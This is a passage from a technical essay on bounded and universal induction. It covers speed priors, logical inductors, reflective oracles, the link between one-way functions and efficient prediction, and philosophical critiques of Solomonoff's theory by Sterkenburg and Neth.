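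Kosoy also proves that optimal estimators exist for some classes of problems. A search over programs illustrates how this is possible when solved examples are easy to produce. Here we can produce them by choosing two primes and multiplying them. With a million solved examples and a million candidate programs, there is a 99% chance that every candidate's average squared error on the examples is within about 0.003 of its true mean. The true mean squared error of the candidate that does best on the examples is then within about 0.006 of the lowest among the million.

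Some polynomial-time rivals run for longer than any candidate the search has time to test. Kosoy's optimal predictor schemes, an earlier form of the idea, address this problem by giving the estimator a second input j that controls its time allowance. The error bound then holds on average over allowances.

To derive the average, let e(j) be the lowest mean squared error that any program of at most log2(j) bits achieves in j steps. The search gets close to e(j), while a rival with j² steps may reach e(j²). As the allowance j goes through 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, e(j) never rises, and it starts at 1/4 or less if the candidates include a program that always answers 1/2. The differences e(j) − e(j²) therefore add up to at most 1/4, so their average over m allowances is at most 1/(4m).

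This bound shrinks very slowly. To bring the average down to 0.01, we need 25 allowances, the last of which has about 40 million digits. The bound also doesn't apply to any particular allowance, since a much better algorithm may need just slightly more time than the estimator has.

### A predictor within its own class

Putnam's construction depends on a program that can look up a predictor's forecasts and do the opposite. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a setting where the construction fails. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about randomised programs that may consult the same oracle, such as "is the probability that this program outputs a 1 greater than p?" If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

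A program could query an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting a 1 is greater than 1/2, then output a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

The measures that programs can compute with a reflective oracle include one, written ξ, that dominates all the others. An ordinary oracle, such as one for the halting problem, doesn't make such a measure computable, because Putnam's construction can use the same oracle.

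Kusum uses ξ to answer the question of rules that predict only some of the bits. Such a rule specifies an interval for the probability of a 1 after each string, and the interval is everything from 0 to 1 where the rule makes no prediction. Suppose the true source respects these intervals. If a program of k bits computes them, then the expected sum of the squared distances between ξ's forecasts and the intervals is at most

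½(k + c) ln 2,

where c does not depend on the rule. If k is 50 and c is 100, this is about 52, no matter what produces the other bits. For the rescaled version of M, the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved for deterministic rules grows like k⁴ × 4^k.

The proof uses the same device as sleeping experts. It compares ξ with a hypothesis that copies ξ's forecast when that forecast is in the permitted interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest endpoint. This hypothesis belongs to the class that ξ dominates, because programs with the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts. Dominance then limits how much the hypothesis can outperform ξ.

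The argument does not carry over directly to P∞. The corresponding hypothesis would copy the forecasts of P∞, but no program can approximate those forecasts from below, and the dominance theorem covers only semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalised version of M learns every computable rule that gives probabilities for selected bits. Kusum leaves this question open, since the new theorem answers it only for ξ.

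Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if infinitely many of its forecasts for a 1 lie between 61% and 69%, then a weighted frequency of 1s among the forecasts between 60% and 70% eventually comes as close as we like to the 60–70% range. The weights fall smoothly to 0 at 60% and 70%. For logical inductors, the corresponding result guarantees convergence only when the answers arrive quickly enough. ξ meets this condition because it receives each bit before it predicts the next.

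Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate ξ's forecasts. But the approximations can't have a computable rate of convergence, because ξ would then be a computable measure that dominates all computable measures, which is impossible. If a reasoner stops the approximation after any computable number of steps, its forecasts are computable, so Putnam's construction applies to them again.

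## Hypotheses that are short but slow to run

M weights programs by length alone. A 100-bit program has the same weight whether it takes a microsecond or a billion years to print the next bit, but a reasoner with a deadline can use only the fast one. The simplest remedy is to run every program for a fixed time and ignore any that haven't finished. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* points out that this also changes the set of hypotheses. The reasoner now acts as if no program over the limit could have produced the data, although it has no evidence for that. However, *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* derives a weaker version of Solomonoff's error bound for a bounded, computable form of induction over programs.

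We can also keep slow programs in the mixture. We can either lower a program's weight as its running time grows, or leave the weights alone and use the reasoner's beliefs about what each unfinished program will print.

### Adding running time to length

Kt is a measure of complexity, due to Levin, that counts both length and time. If a program p has |p| bits and takes t steps to print x, its Kt-cost is

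|p| + log2(t),

and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The logarithm makes sense given how long it takes to find a program. Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time proportional to its prior probability. The version in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) doubles the total time limit until some program solves the problem. If a program p with prior probability 2^(−|p|) solves it in t steps, the search takes at most 2 × 2^|p| × t steps. The logarithm of 2^|p| × t is the program's Kt-cost.

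Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) uses a similar search. In phase i, it runs every program of k ≤ i bits for 2^(i−k) steps, and each program that prints x in that phase adds 2^(−i) × 2^(−k) to the probability of x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the result is equal, up to a constant factor, to the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t over the programs that print x. Length counts twice, because a longer program gets less time in each phase and also has a smaller weight when it finishes. They propose a variant, S_Kt, in which length counts once:

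S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t over the programs p that print x.

Suppose a 100-bit program takes 2^40 microseconds, or about 13 days, to print a string, and a 130-bit program takes 2^5 microseconds. (Measuring time in microseconds instead of steps changes every cost by the same amount.)

| Weighting | 100 bits, 2^40 μs | 130 bits, 2^5 μs | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2^(−100) | 2^(−130) | the first by 2^30 |
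| S_Kt | 2^(−140) | 2^(−135) | the second by 2^5 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−240) | 2^(−265) | the first by 2^25 |

Schmidhuber's Speed Prior therefore gives the slow program more weight here, despite its name. Both it and S_Kt still limit the total weight of slow programs. Under S_Kt, for example, all the strings that no program can print within a million steps have a combined probability of at most one in a million.

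In the discussion under *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter suggested weights that fall faster than 2^(−|p|) as program length |p| grows. Another replied that the winning program might then be one that itself approximates induction over programs. Such a program needs a limit on its steps, so it would predict a "doomsday" when the limit runs out, and no data could refute that prediction before then.

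### How well speed priors predict

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n³ steps. Then S_Kt gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n³, so its log loss is at most

100 + 3 log2(n).

Over a million bits, S_Kt's total loss is at most about 160 bits, while M's is at most 100. The predictor always guesses the more probable value, so each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss. S_Kt therefore makes at most about 160 wrong guesses.

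Unlike M, S_Kt dominates no measure, because of the logarithmic term. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so the probabilities S_Kt gives to the strings of length n sum to at most 1/n. If S_Kt dominated a measure with constant C, this sum would have to be at least C for every n.

Filan and colleagues extend the bound to noisy data. They assume that a program can compute the source's probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. If each prediction's loss is between 0 and 1, as when we count errors, S_Kt's expected total loss over n predictions exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most O(√(n log n)). On a sequence without noise, the excess is O(log n).

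Filan and colleagues prove only the result for sequences without noise for Schmidhuber's prior. On noisy data, the program must read the noise as input, and this prior counts those input bits twice. The lower bound on its probability for x is then μ(x)² divided by a polynomial, where μ is the source. This resembles the β = 2 bound for the original Demski prior, which was also useless on noisy data. They suspect that the stronger result is false for Schmidhuber's prior, but they don't prove this.

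Unlike M, both priors can be computed to any fixed relative accuracy. For Schmidhuber's prior, this takes time exponential in the length of the string. A 20-bit string has a probability of at least about 2^(−40), ignoring smaller factors, and the phases after phase k can add at most 2^(−k) to the total, so about 40 phases, or some 10^14 steps, are enough. The known method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. After k phases, long programs that print the string as soon as they have read their input could still add about 1/k, so the same 20-bit string could require over a million phases, and phase 1,000,000 alone takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

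Both priors are faster to compute on easy data. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time on it and S_Kt takes exponential time. But neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all strings. If S_Kt were, then Putnam's sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of what S_Kt predicts, would also be computable in polynomial time. S_Kt would get every bit of that sequence wrong, which contradicts the loss bound, since the bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence.

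A polynomial-time predictor is possible if we fix the polynomial in advance, as with the time-limited rivals earlier. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 predictor by Vovk that covers only sources within the chosen limits. S_Kt needs no such choice but takes far longer to compute.

### Replacing unknown outputs with beliefs

The second approach keeps M's weights. M(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the inputs p that are just long enough to make the universal machine U print x. A bounded reasoner often doesn't know whether a given p belongs in this sum, but a logical inductor has a price for the sentence that says so. On day n we can therefore calculate

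the sum of 2^(−|p|) × Pₙ("p is just long enough to make U print x")

over all inputs p of at most k bits. As n grows, each price converges, and so does this finite sum. If we then let k grow, we get a limit B(x), which is the same sum over all inputs with P∞ in place of Pₙ. The properties of B below are a derivation from the earlier theorems on limiting beliefs, not a published result. We take Γ to be PA and assume that PA is consistent.

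For each input p, there are three possibilities:

- The sentence is true. A finite run of U then confirms it, so PA proves it and P∞ gives it probability 1.
- PA refutes the sentence, for instance because U prints something else. P∞ then gives it probability 0.
- The sentence is false but PA can't refute it, because U gets stuck and PA can't prove that it does. By non-dogmatism, P∞ gives it a positive probability.

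The first group alone contributes M(x), so B(x) ≥ M(x) for every x. Therefore B dominates M with C = 1, and B's log loss is at most M's on every string.

B is also a semimeasure. PA proves that if an input is just long enough to make U print x, no extension of it is also just long enough. In every world consistent with PA, the inputs that count towards x therefore have a total weight of at most 1. B(x) is the average of this total over the worlds, weighted by P∞. In each world, the totals for x0 and x1 sum to at most the total for x, so their averages satisfy B(x0) + B(x1) ≤ B(x).

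The inputs in the third group can make a large difference. For example, one program searches for a contradiction in PA. If it finds one after s steps, it prints a sequence whose nth bit is 1 if program n outputs 1 on input 0 within s steps, and 0 otherwise. The search never succeeds, so this program adds nothing to M. But P∞ gives "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability. In worlds where that sentence is true, s is larger than every ordinary number, because PA proves for each such number that the search has found nothing by then. Every program that really outputs 1 has done so before step s, so in these worlds the search program prints a separating sequence.

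If its code has ℓ bits, then for every n, B gives the length-n prefixes of separating sequences a total probability of at least 2^(−ℓ) × P∞("PA is inconsistent"). As shown earlier, the total probability M gives these prefixes tends to 0 as n grows. B therefore strictly dominates M, by an argument similar to the one for P∞ on fresh predicates.

These properties are guaranteed only in the limit. On a particular day, the prices may not satisfy the relations between inputs, so the sum may not be a semimeasure. The order of the limits also matters. If k grows along with n, the sum always includes long inputs whose prices may be far from their limits, so it may not converge to B(x).

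### Should slow hypotheses lose probability?

The two approaches can give very different predictions from the same programs. Suppose the 100-bit and 130-bit programs above both fit the data so far, and the fast one prints a 1 next. The slow one needs 13 days to print its next bit, and the prediction is due tomorrow.

With S_Kt's weights, the fast program has 32/33 of the two programs' combined weight, so the probability of a 1 is at least 32/33, or about 97%. With length weights, the slow program has about a billion times the weight of the fast one, so the predicted probability of a 1 is almost equal to the reasoner's probability that the slow program will print a 1. If the reasoner has no idea what the slow program will print, it predicts about 50%, and the fast program's output has almost no effect.

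This is the practical case for a time penalty, because a hypothesis that nobody can run in time shouldn't outweigh one that works. But how well the example supports a penalty depends on the reasoner's beliefs. If the two programs have agreed on a million bits, a sensible reasoner would expect them to agree on the next one, and would use the fast program's output as evidence about the slow one's. The belief-weighted mixture then predicts well too, if the reasoner has learned to make such inferences by the deadline.

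The main argument against penalizing slow theories is that a long simulation time doesn't seem to be evidence against a theory. Suppose that an exact simulation of n quantum particles takes 2^n steps on an ordinary computer. Kt then adds 300 bits to the complexity of a theory about 300 particles, which reduces its weight by a factor of 2^300 compared with an equally short theory that is quick to simulate. Few people would consider quantum mechanics less likely for this reason.

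The penalty also weakens the guarantees. If a program with a 100-bit code takes 2^n steps to print the first n bits of a sequence, the bound on S_Kt's log loss is 100 + n bits. This is worse than the n bits that coin-flip guessing would lose, even though M would lose at most 100 bits in total.

A defender of the penalty can reply that a bounded reasoner must approximate anyway. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* argues that a simple, inexact model can predict better than chance if it is likely to be a coarse-grained version of the true program. Its example is a simple cellular automaton (a grid of cells that follow a local rule) that predicts whether neighbouring regions of a more complicated one will have the same density of black and white. But this is a reason to calculate with the quick model, which one can do while still believing the slow theory. I find the penalty easier to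 defend as a rule for allocating computing time than as a reason to think slow hypotheses are less likely to be true.

### One-way functions

Cryptography poses a further obstacle that neither approach removes. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes may be one, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes, but no one has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, a standard construction turns them into pseudorandom functions. These are quick to compute with a secret key, but without the key no polynomial-time test can distinguish their outputs from coin flips.

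Suppose a source prints random inputs, each followed by the pseudorandom function's one-bit answer, and its program consists of 300 bits of code and a 1,000-bit key. On any number of pairs, M can lose at most 1,300 bits more than someone who knows the key. If the program takes 2^40 steps to print a million pairs, S_Kt can lose at most 1,340 bits more on them. But for most keys, a polynomial-time predictor loses almost one bit on every answer, or about a million bits in total.

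To see why, suppose an efficient predictor did noticeably better than chance. We could then test an unknown function by showing the predictor some of its values and asking for the value at a new input. The predictor would be right noticeably more than half the time if the function were pseudorandom, but only half the time if it were truly random. We could therefore tell the two apart efficiently, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, use this argument to show that one-way functions rule out even weak forms of efficient learning if the learner must handle every efficiently computable rule. Narrower classes of rules may still be learnable.

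Unlike Putnam's sequence, this one quick source defeats every polynomial-time predictor, even those that run much longer than it does. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for sleeping experts, because a predictor using that method would need a separate program for each of the 2^1000 keys. S_Kt's time penalty doesn't help either, because it accounts for the time to run the program with the right key but not the time to find that key. In the belief-weighted mixture, a reasoner with polynomial-time prices can do little better than assign each new answer a probability of 1/2.

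### Efficient prediction without one-way functions

Russell Impagliazzo and Levin connected the two questions in 1990. As stated in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026), their theorem is that "universal extrapolation" is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation means that, for any efficient program that turns coin flips into data, an efficient algorithm can take the data and produce coin flips that could have led to them, with nearly the right probabilities. We can then predict what comes next by running the program again on the recovered coin flips. This version of the theorem requires the algorithm to succeed only at infinitely many input lengths. According to slides by Hirahara and Nanashima, the 1990 paper gave the high-level ideas but no formal statements.

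*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) adds an equivalent condition. Universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when it is mildly hard, on average, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit. Efficient prediction is therefore closely tied to recognising which strings have short, fast programs.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, study what a predictor could do if one-way functions did not exist but NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check, were still hard on average. Their method can learn distributions that change in response to earlier data, without knowing the underlying source. But according to Goldberg and colleagues, the time needed to sample continuations this way can be exponential in the data's computational depth, which is high for strings whose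 short descriptions are slow to run. Depth is −log2 of the probability that time-limited programs produce a string, minus the string's prefix complexity. If these are 700 and 100, the depth is 600, and the procedure could take about 2^600 steps.

Hirahara and Nanashima, in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, avoid this extra computation by making a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate the time-bounded complexity of every string. The assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on average. Their algorithm then predicts any source that runs in time t, using time polynomial in t and the other parameters.

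The method divides the data into blocks. When predicting within a block, it gives the time-limited programs the earlier blocks as "advice", which they can read without penalty, and conditions only on the part of the current block already seen. Under the assumption, data from a source with an s-bit program typically have a total depth of at most a constant times s. With enough blocks, the average depth of a block given the earlier ones is then on the order of log t, so sampling takes polynomial time for most blocks.

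Treating all the earlier data as advice would not guarantee correct predictions. Each block can add extra log loss on the order of log t, so the blocks must be long enough to keep the average extra loss per symbol small. If the extra loss is 40 bits per block, blocks of 4,000 symbols reduce that average to 0.01 bits.

The method needs a great deal of data. Suppose the source has a 1,300-bit program and prints one bit at a time, and we want at least 90% of the predicted probabilities to be within 0.1 of the true ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound that Goldberg and colleagues report requires about 1.3 × 10^14 bits. Solomonoff's method, which has no time limit, needs about 1.3 million. Whether an efficient method can work with that little data is an open problem.

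Similar links exist for quantum computers, which can efficiently sample some sources that ordinary computers may need exponential time to sample. *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage, or, Towards Cryptography from #P-Hardness* (2024) relates the difficulty of extrapolating such sources to one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) considers quantum cryptographic schemes whose relevant distributions an ordinary computer can sample. Any secure scheme of this kind implies that some ordinary one-way function is secure against quantum computers, because otherwise universal extrapolation would break the scheme.

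## Whether these are simplicity priors

A prior that favours simple sequences must give simple strings at least a certain probability and complex strings at most a certain probability. If we take M as the standard of simplicity, a prior P meets the first condition when P(x) ≥ C·M(x) for some constant C > 0 and every string x, and the second when P(x) ≤ D·M(x) for some constant D and every x.

Every semimeasure ρ that a program can approximate from below meets the upper demand, because M dominates ρ. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the constant as D = 2^K(ρ). P∞ meets the lower demand by the dominance theorem but fails the upper one because the dominance is strict.

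The exceptions are rare. The probabilities of the 2^n strings of length n sum to 1 under P∞, so at most one string in a thousand can have a probability above 1000 × 2^(−n). M gives every string of length n at least a constant times 2^(−n). P∞ is therefore at most a fixed multiple of M on at least 99.9% of the strings of each length. This is true of every measure, so it can't be used to determine which complex strings a prior may favour.

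Gregory Chaitin's number Ω illustrates what the weaker requirement allows. Ω is the probability that a universal machine for self-delimiting programs halts when its input is coin flips. M treats the binary digits of Ω much like coin flips, giving the first n of them a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−n). Yet a program can approximate Ω from below by running more and more inputs for longer and longer, and each digit of the estimate eventually settles. An equal mixture of the normalized version of M and the measure that assigns probability 1 to Ω's digits is limit-computable and dominates M with constant 1/2. This mixture gives the first 1,000 digits of Ω a probability of at least 1/2, while M gives them roughly 2^(−1000).

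### An upper bound from a halting oracle

P∞ has an upper bound, but the bound requires a more powerful machine than the one that defines M. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this bound, but the short derivation below obtains it from standard facts.

A halting oracle tells us whether any given program ever halts. Suppose we want to know P∞(x) to within 0.001. For any day m and fraction y, we can write a program that searches from day m onwards for a day on which the price of x differs from y by 0.001 or more, and halts if it finds one. We ask the oracle about each pair of m and y in turn. Since the price converges, the oracle eventually answers "no" for some pair, and that y is within 0.001 of P∞(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves the general result that the limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can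 compute to any accuracy.

Let M^H be the universal semimeasure for machines that can consult the oracle. It dominates every measure that such a machine can compute, and P∞ is one of these. If the oracle program for P∞ has a code of ℓ bits, then for every string x

C·M(x) ≤ P∞(x) ≤ 2^ℓ·M^H(x).

Garrabrant and colleagues proved the left half, and the right half follows from the derivation just given. Their proof gives no value for C, but ℓ is roughly the combined length of the inductor's program and the search described above. The modified Demski prior is also limit-computable, so it has an upper bound of the same form.

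P∞ can therefore give a complex string a much higher probability than M does only if the string is simple for a machine with the oracle. If P∞ gives x more than k × 2^ℓ times the probability that M does, then M^H gives x more than k times the probability that M does.

We can describe this kind of simplicity without mentioning an oracle. Suppose an ordinary program prints an endless list of strings, and we measure how often x occurs among the first n entries as n grows. *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) reports that these limiting frequencies give an equivalent definition of the oracle machine's universal prior over finite objects. For example, a program can repeatedly improve its estimate of Ω and print the first 1,000 digits each time. From some point on, every entry is correct, so the true digits have a limiting frequency of 1. These digits are as complex as coin flips for an ordinary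 machine, but very simple for a machine with the oracle.

The bounds on P∞ for these digits are so far apart that they are almost uninformative. The lower bound is around 2^(−1000), and the upper bound doesn't shrink as we add digits. Uniform non-dogmatism guarantees a positive probability for the list of axioms "bit n is the nth digit of Ω". But PA can prove the values of only finitely many of Ω's digits, so this guarantee does not by itself give the true digits a fixed positive probability. The strings that P∞ is known to favour are beginnings of separating sequences.

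### Why nothing limit-computable reaches the top

The upper gap is strict too: P∞ does not dominate M^H. To see this, let a program with the oracle compute P∞'s prediction for each bit to within 0.01 and write the bit that seems less likely. Each bit it writes has a probability of at most 0.51, so P∞ gives the first n bits at most 0.51^n. M^H gives them at least some fixed w > 0, because an oracle program prints the sequence. Even if w is only 2^(−10,000), M^H gives the first 10,300 bits a higher probability than P∞ does, and its advantage nearly doubles with each further bit. ∎

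This is Putnam's construction with "limit-computable" in place of "computable". In general, no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* has a version for distributions over individual strings and credits it to Marcus Hutter.

It follows that P∞ has no special position between M and M^H. Let z be the sequence just constructed. An equal mixture of P∞ and the measure that assigns probability 1 to z is limit-computable and strictly dominates P∞. Applying the same step to this mixture gives a measure that strictly dominates it, and the step can be repeated indefinitely.

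M is nevertheless a natural benchmark. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures, sorted by how well programs can compute them. The largest of the seven that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate is the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, which M represents, so no logical inductor could dominate a larger class on the list. Hutter adds that larger classes outside the list can also be dominated, with no largest one.

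### The classes of universal priors

Wood and colleagues showed that Solomonoff's priors and universal mixtures are the same class, and that the lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate all the others form a larger class.

The difference lies in how much probability the prior leaks. For any of Solomonoff's priors M, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every string x of length n,

(M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1))/M(x) ≥ c·2^(−K(n)).

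A short program can read a description of n, run the universal machine on the rest of the input until it has printed n bits, and then stop. Any string that the machine's output can begin with is therefore the complete output for some input, so a universal mixture must leak probability at every string, including the empty one.

A dominant semimeasure need not be a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure, halve its values on all strings of two or more bits, and give the strings 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because no probability falls by more than half. But it isn't a universal mixture, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to 1, and a universal mixture's sum to less.

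P∞ leaks nowhere, which excludes it from the smaller class. It is also outside the larger class, because it is not lower semicomputable.

| Prior | At least a constant times M | At most a constant times M | Approximable from below | Limit-computable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dominant semimeasure with no leak at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalized M | Yes | No | No | Yes |
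| Modified Demski prior | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| P∞ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| M^H | Yes | No | No | No |

The convergence proofs need only dominance, which every prior in the table has. Wood and colleagues therefore ask whether the extra properties of Solomonoff's priors affect prediction at all.

### How much the early predictions can vary

Dominance alone does not determine any finite number of predictions. Suppose a measure dominates M, and we change only its first 100 predictions, giving each possible bit a probability of at least 1%. The new measure gives every string at least 0.01^100 times its old probability, so it still dominates M, and the upper bound on its extra log loss rises by at most 665 bits. Yet it could assign a probability of 99% to a 1 after every run of 0s among the first 99 bits.

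Choosing one of Solomonoff's priors does not remove this freedom. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts a natural universal machine, for which "all 0s" has the shortest program, with a "gruesome" one that has a shorter program for "ten 0s, then 1s" than for "all 0s". The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds that are green if observed so far and blue otherwise.

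Consider an extreme case, a universal mixture that gives "ten 0s, then 1s" all but a millionth of its weight. The theorem of Wood and colleagues implies that some universal machine has exactly this mixture as its version of M. After ten 0s, the mixture gives a 1 a probability of at least 99.9999%.

If the next bit is a 0, the mixture loses at least about 20 bits. Another hypothesis of the same kind may then take over and cause the same error at the twelfth bit. The weight of "all 0s" limits how often this can happen. A weight of 2^(−1000) allows 50 such errors, and a smaller weight allows more.

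In one sense, the choice between two fixed universal machines matters less as a sequence gets longer. Sterkenburg notes that the nth roots of the probabilities the two machines give to the sequence's first n bits converge. But for any two of Solomonoff's priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Hutter argued that the weights 2^(−K(i)) are optimal among universal mixtures, because they are at least a constant times any other permissible weights. Sterkenburg objects that every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights of this optimal kind, so the criterion does not narrow the choice of prior. K also depends on a universal machine, so using these weights still requires choosing one.

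### Simplicity or effectiveness

Many writers present Solomonoff's theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in two steps:

1. Solomonoff's predictors are those that favour compressible sequences.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.

The conclusion is that favouring simplicity makes a predictor reliable. The argument seems informative because it connects a preference for simplicity with finding the truth.

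Sterkenburg then translates each step. Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over lower semicomputable semimeasures, so using one means assuming that the data source is effective in this sense. "Essentially every case" means every case in which the source is effective. The translated argument shows that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable when the source is effective. If assuming an effective source amounts to preferring simplicity, then the proof also has to assume that the world is simple.

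Two further facts support this diagnosis. Reliability extends to Wood and colleagues' larger class of priors, so it does not require the specific bias of Solomonoff's priors. The link with program length depends on how we write the prior down. We get the same class of priors if the input comes from a coin that lands 1 with probability 90%, provided we adjust the universal machines. Ten 1s then have probability 0.35 and ten 0s have probability 10^(−10), though both inputs are ten bits long.

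Sterkenburg also develops a serious reply. The conclusion of every valid proof is contained in its premises, but a proof can still be valuable if it connects ideas that seemed distinct. So the question is whether compressibility is a natural notion of simplicity. One can argue that it is, because any method of description needs a decoding procedure, and a machine can carry out any such procedure. A universal machine then covers every method of description, up to a constant, and it is hard to think of a more general standard.

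Sterkenburg answers that the constant matters too much. A suitable choice of machine can give a single finite string almost any complexity. The reply works better for infinite sequences, because we can ask how fast their complexity grows. The complexity of the first n bits grows at most logarithmically with n for a computable sequence, but in proportion to n for coin flips. The choice of machine doesn't change this difference. In that sense M favours simple sequences, even though it provides no neutral ranking of 20-bit strings.

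The theorems about P∞ fit Sterkenburg's diagnosis better than they fit the argument for Occam's razor. Logical inductors might seem to supply the missing justification, because their definition implies a preference for short descriptions without mentioning description length. But the proofs about P∞ use M only as something that traders can approximate from below, and the Occam bounds hold for any other weights with that property. If both the traders and the market had a halting oracle, the same proof would show that the limiting beliefs dominate M^H, so what counts as simple would change with what the traders could compute.

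### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the usual answers to two objections against Solomonoff's theory can't both be right. The argument has six steps:

1. Different universal machines give different priors, and nothing in the theory favours one machine. The predictions therefore seem arbitrary.
2. The convergence answer is that any two of these priors dominate each other, so neither gives probability 0 to an event that the other considers possible. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, each prior is then certain that its largest disagreement with the other, over all events, will tend to 0 as data accumulate. (Neth normalizes the priors so that the theorem applies.)
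3. No program can compute any of these priors, so nobody can use them.
4. The approximation answer is that we can use computable approximations instead.
5. An approximation that someone can use is a computable measure. By Putnam's construction, it gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability.
6. The condition for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can then fail, so approximations need not converge.

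The approximation answer thus removes the basis for the convergence answer. Neth also cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's theorem that if one prior assigns an event positive probability and another assigns it probability 0, the first assigns positive probability to polarization, in which the largest disagreement between them tends to 1.

For example, let one reasoner use the uniform measure and another an equal mixture of the uniform measure and "all 0s". At the start, the first gives probability 0 to every bit being 0, and the second gives it probability 1/2. After both see twenty 0s, the first still gives probability 0 to all later bits being 0, while the second is about 99.9999% sure of it, so the same data have increased their disagreement almost to the maximum.

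Each acceptable approximation rules out some computable sequence, so requiring them all to agree about which events have probability 0 would make them all rule out the same one. Neth sees this requirement as giving up the aim of a prior that can learn every computable pattern.

Sterkenburg raises a related problem about what counts as an approximation. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within a given time limit. Every computable predictor, including both reasoners in the example, then approximates some version of M.

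### Do logical inductors escape it?

A logical inductor seems to avoid Neth's fifth step because it is not a single computable measure. It keeps revising its prices, and their limit P∞ gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

Whether this helps depends on how fast the computation runs compared with how fast the data arrive. Suppose first that all prices reach their limits before each prediction. If a computable source generates the data, the limiting beliefs of any two inductors dominate the source. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that, with probability 1, both come to agree with the source and so with each other.

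For other data, the convergence answer is weaker than it is for Solomonoff's priors. Those priors dominate one another, but it is an open question whether the limiting beliefs of two inductors must do so, at least for the universal inductors discussed earlier. If one inductor's limiting beliefs gave positive probability to an event to which the other's gave probability zero, Nielsen and Stewart's theorem would apply to the limits themselves.

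In practice, a reasoner has to predict each bit from the prices of some particular day. If a program sets this schedule of days, the forecasts are computable, and Neth's argument applies to them unchanged. Two reasoners with different inductors, or with the same inductor and different schedules, may each rule out a computable sequence that the other allows, so logical inductors do not avoid the dilemma.

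Neth considers the objection that an approximation is only a tool for reporting one's real prior, which could be uncomputable. He answers that it is unclear whether any physical agent could have an uncomputable prior, since physical agents seem able to represent and act on only computable ones. A reasoner who runs a logical inductor could argue that P∞ is its prior because the inductor's prices converge to P∞. But a reasoner who runs a program that approximates M from below could make the same argument for M.

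A logical inductor has the advantage that its criterion applies to its prices as well as to their limit, P∞, which is a reason to act on the prices even if nobody can adopt P∞. But the criterion does not restrict the prices on any single day, so two reasoners with the same P∞ can disagree completely for a long time.
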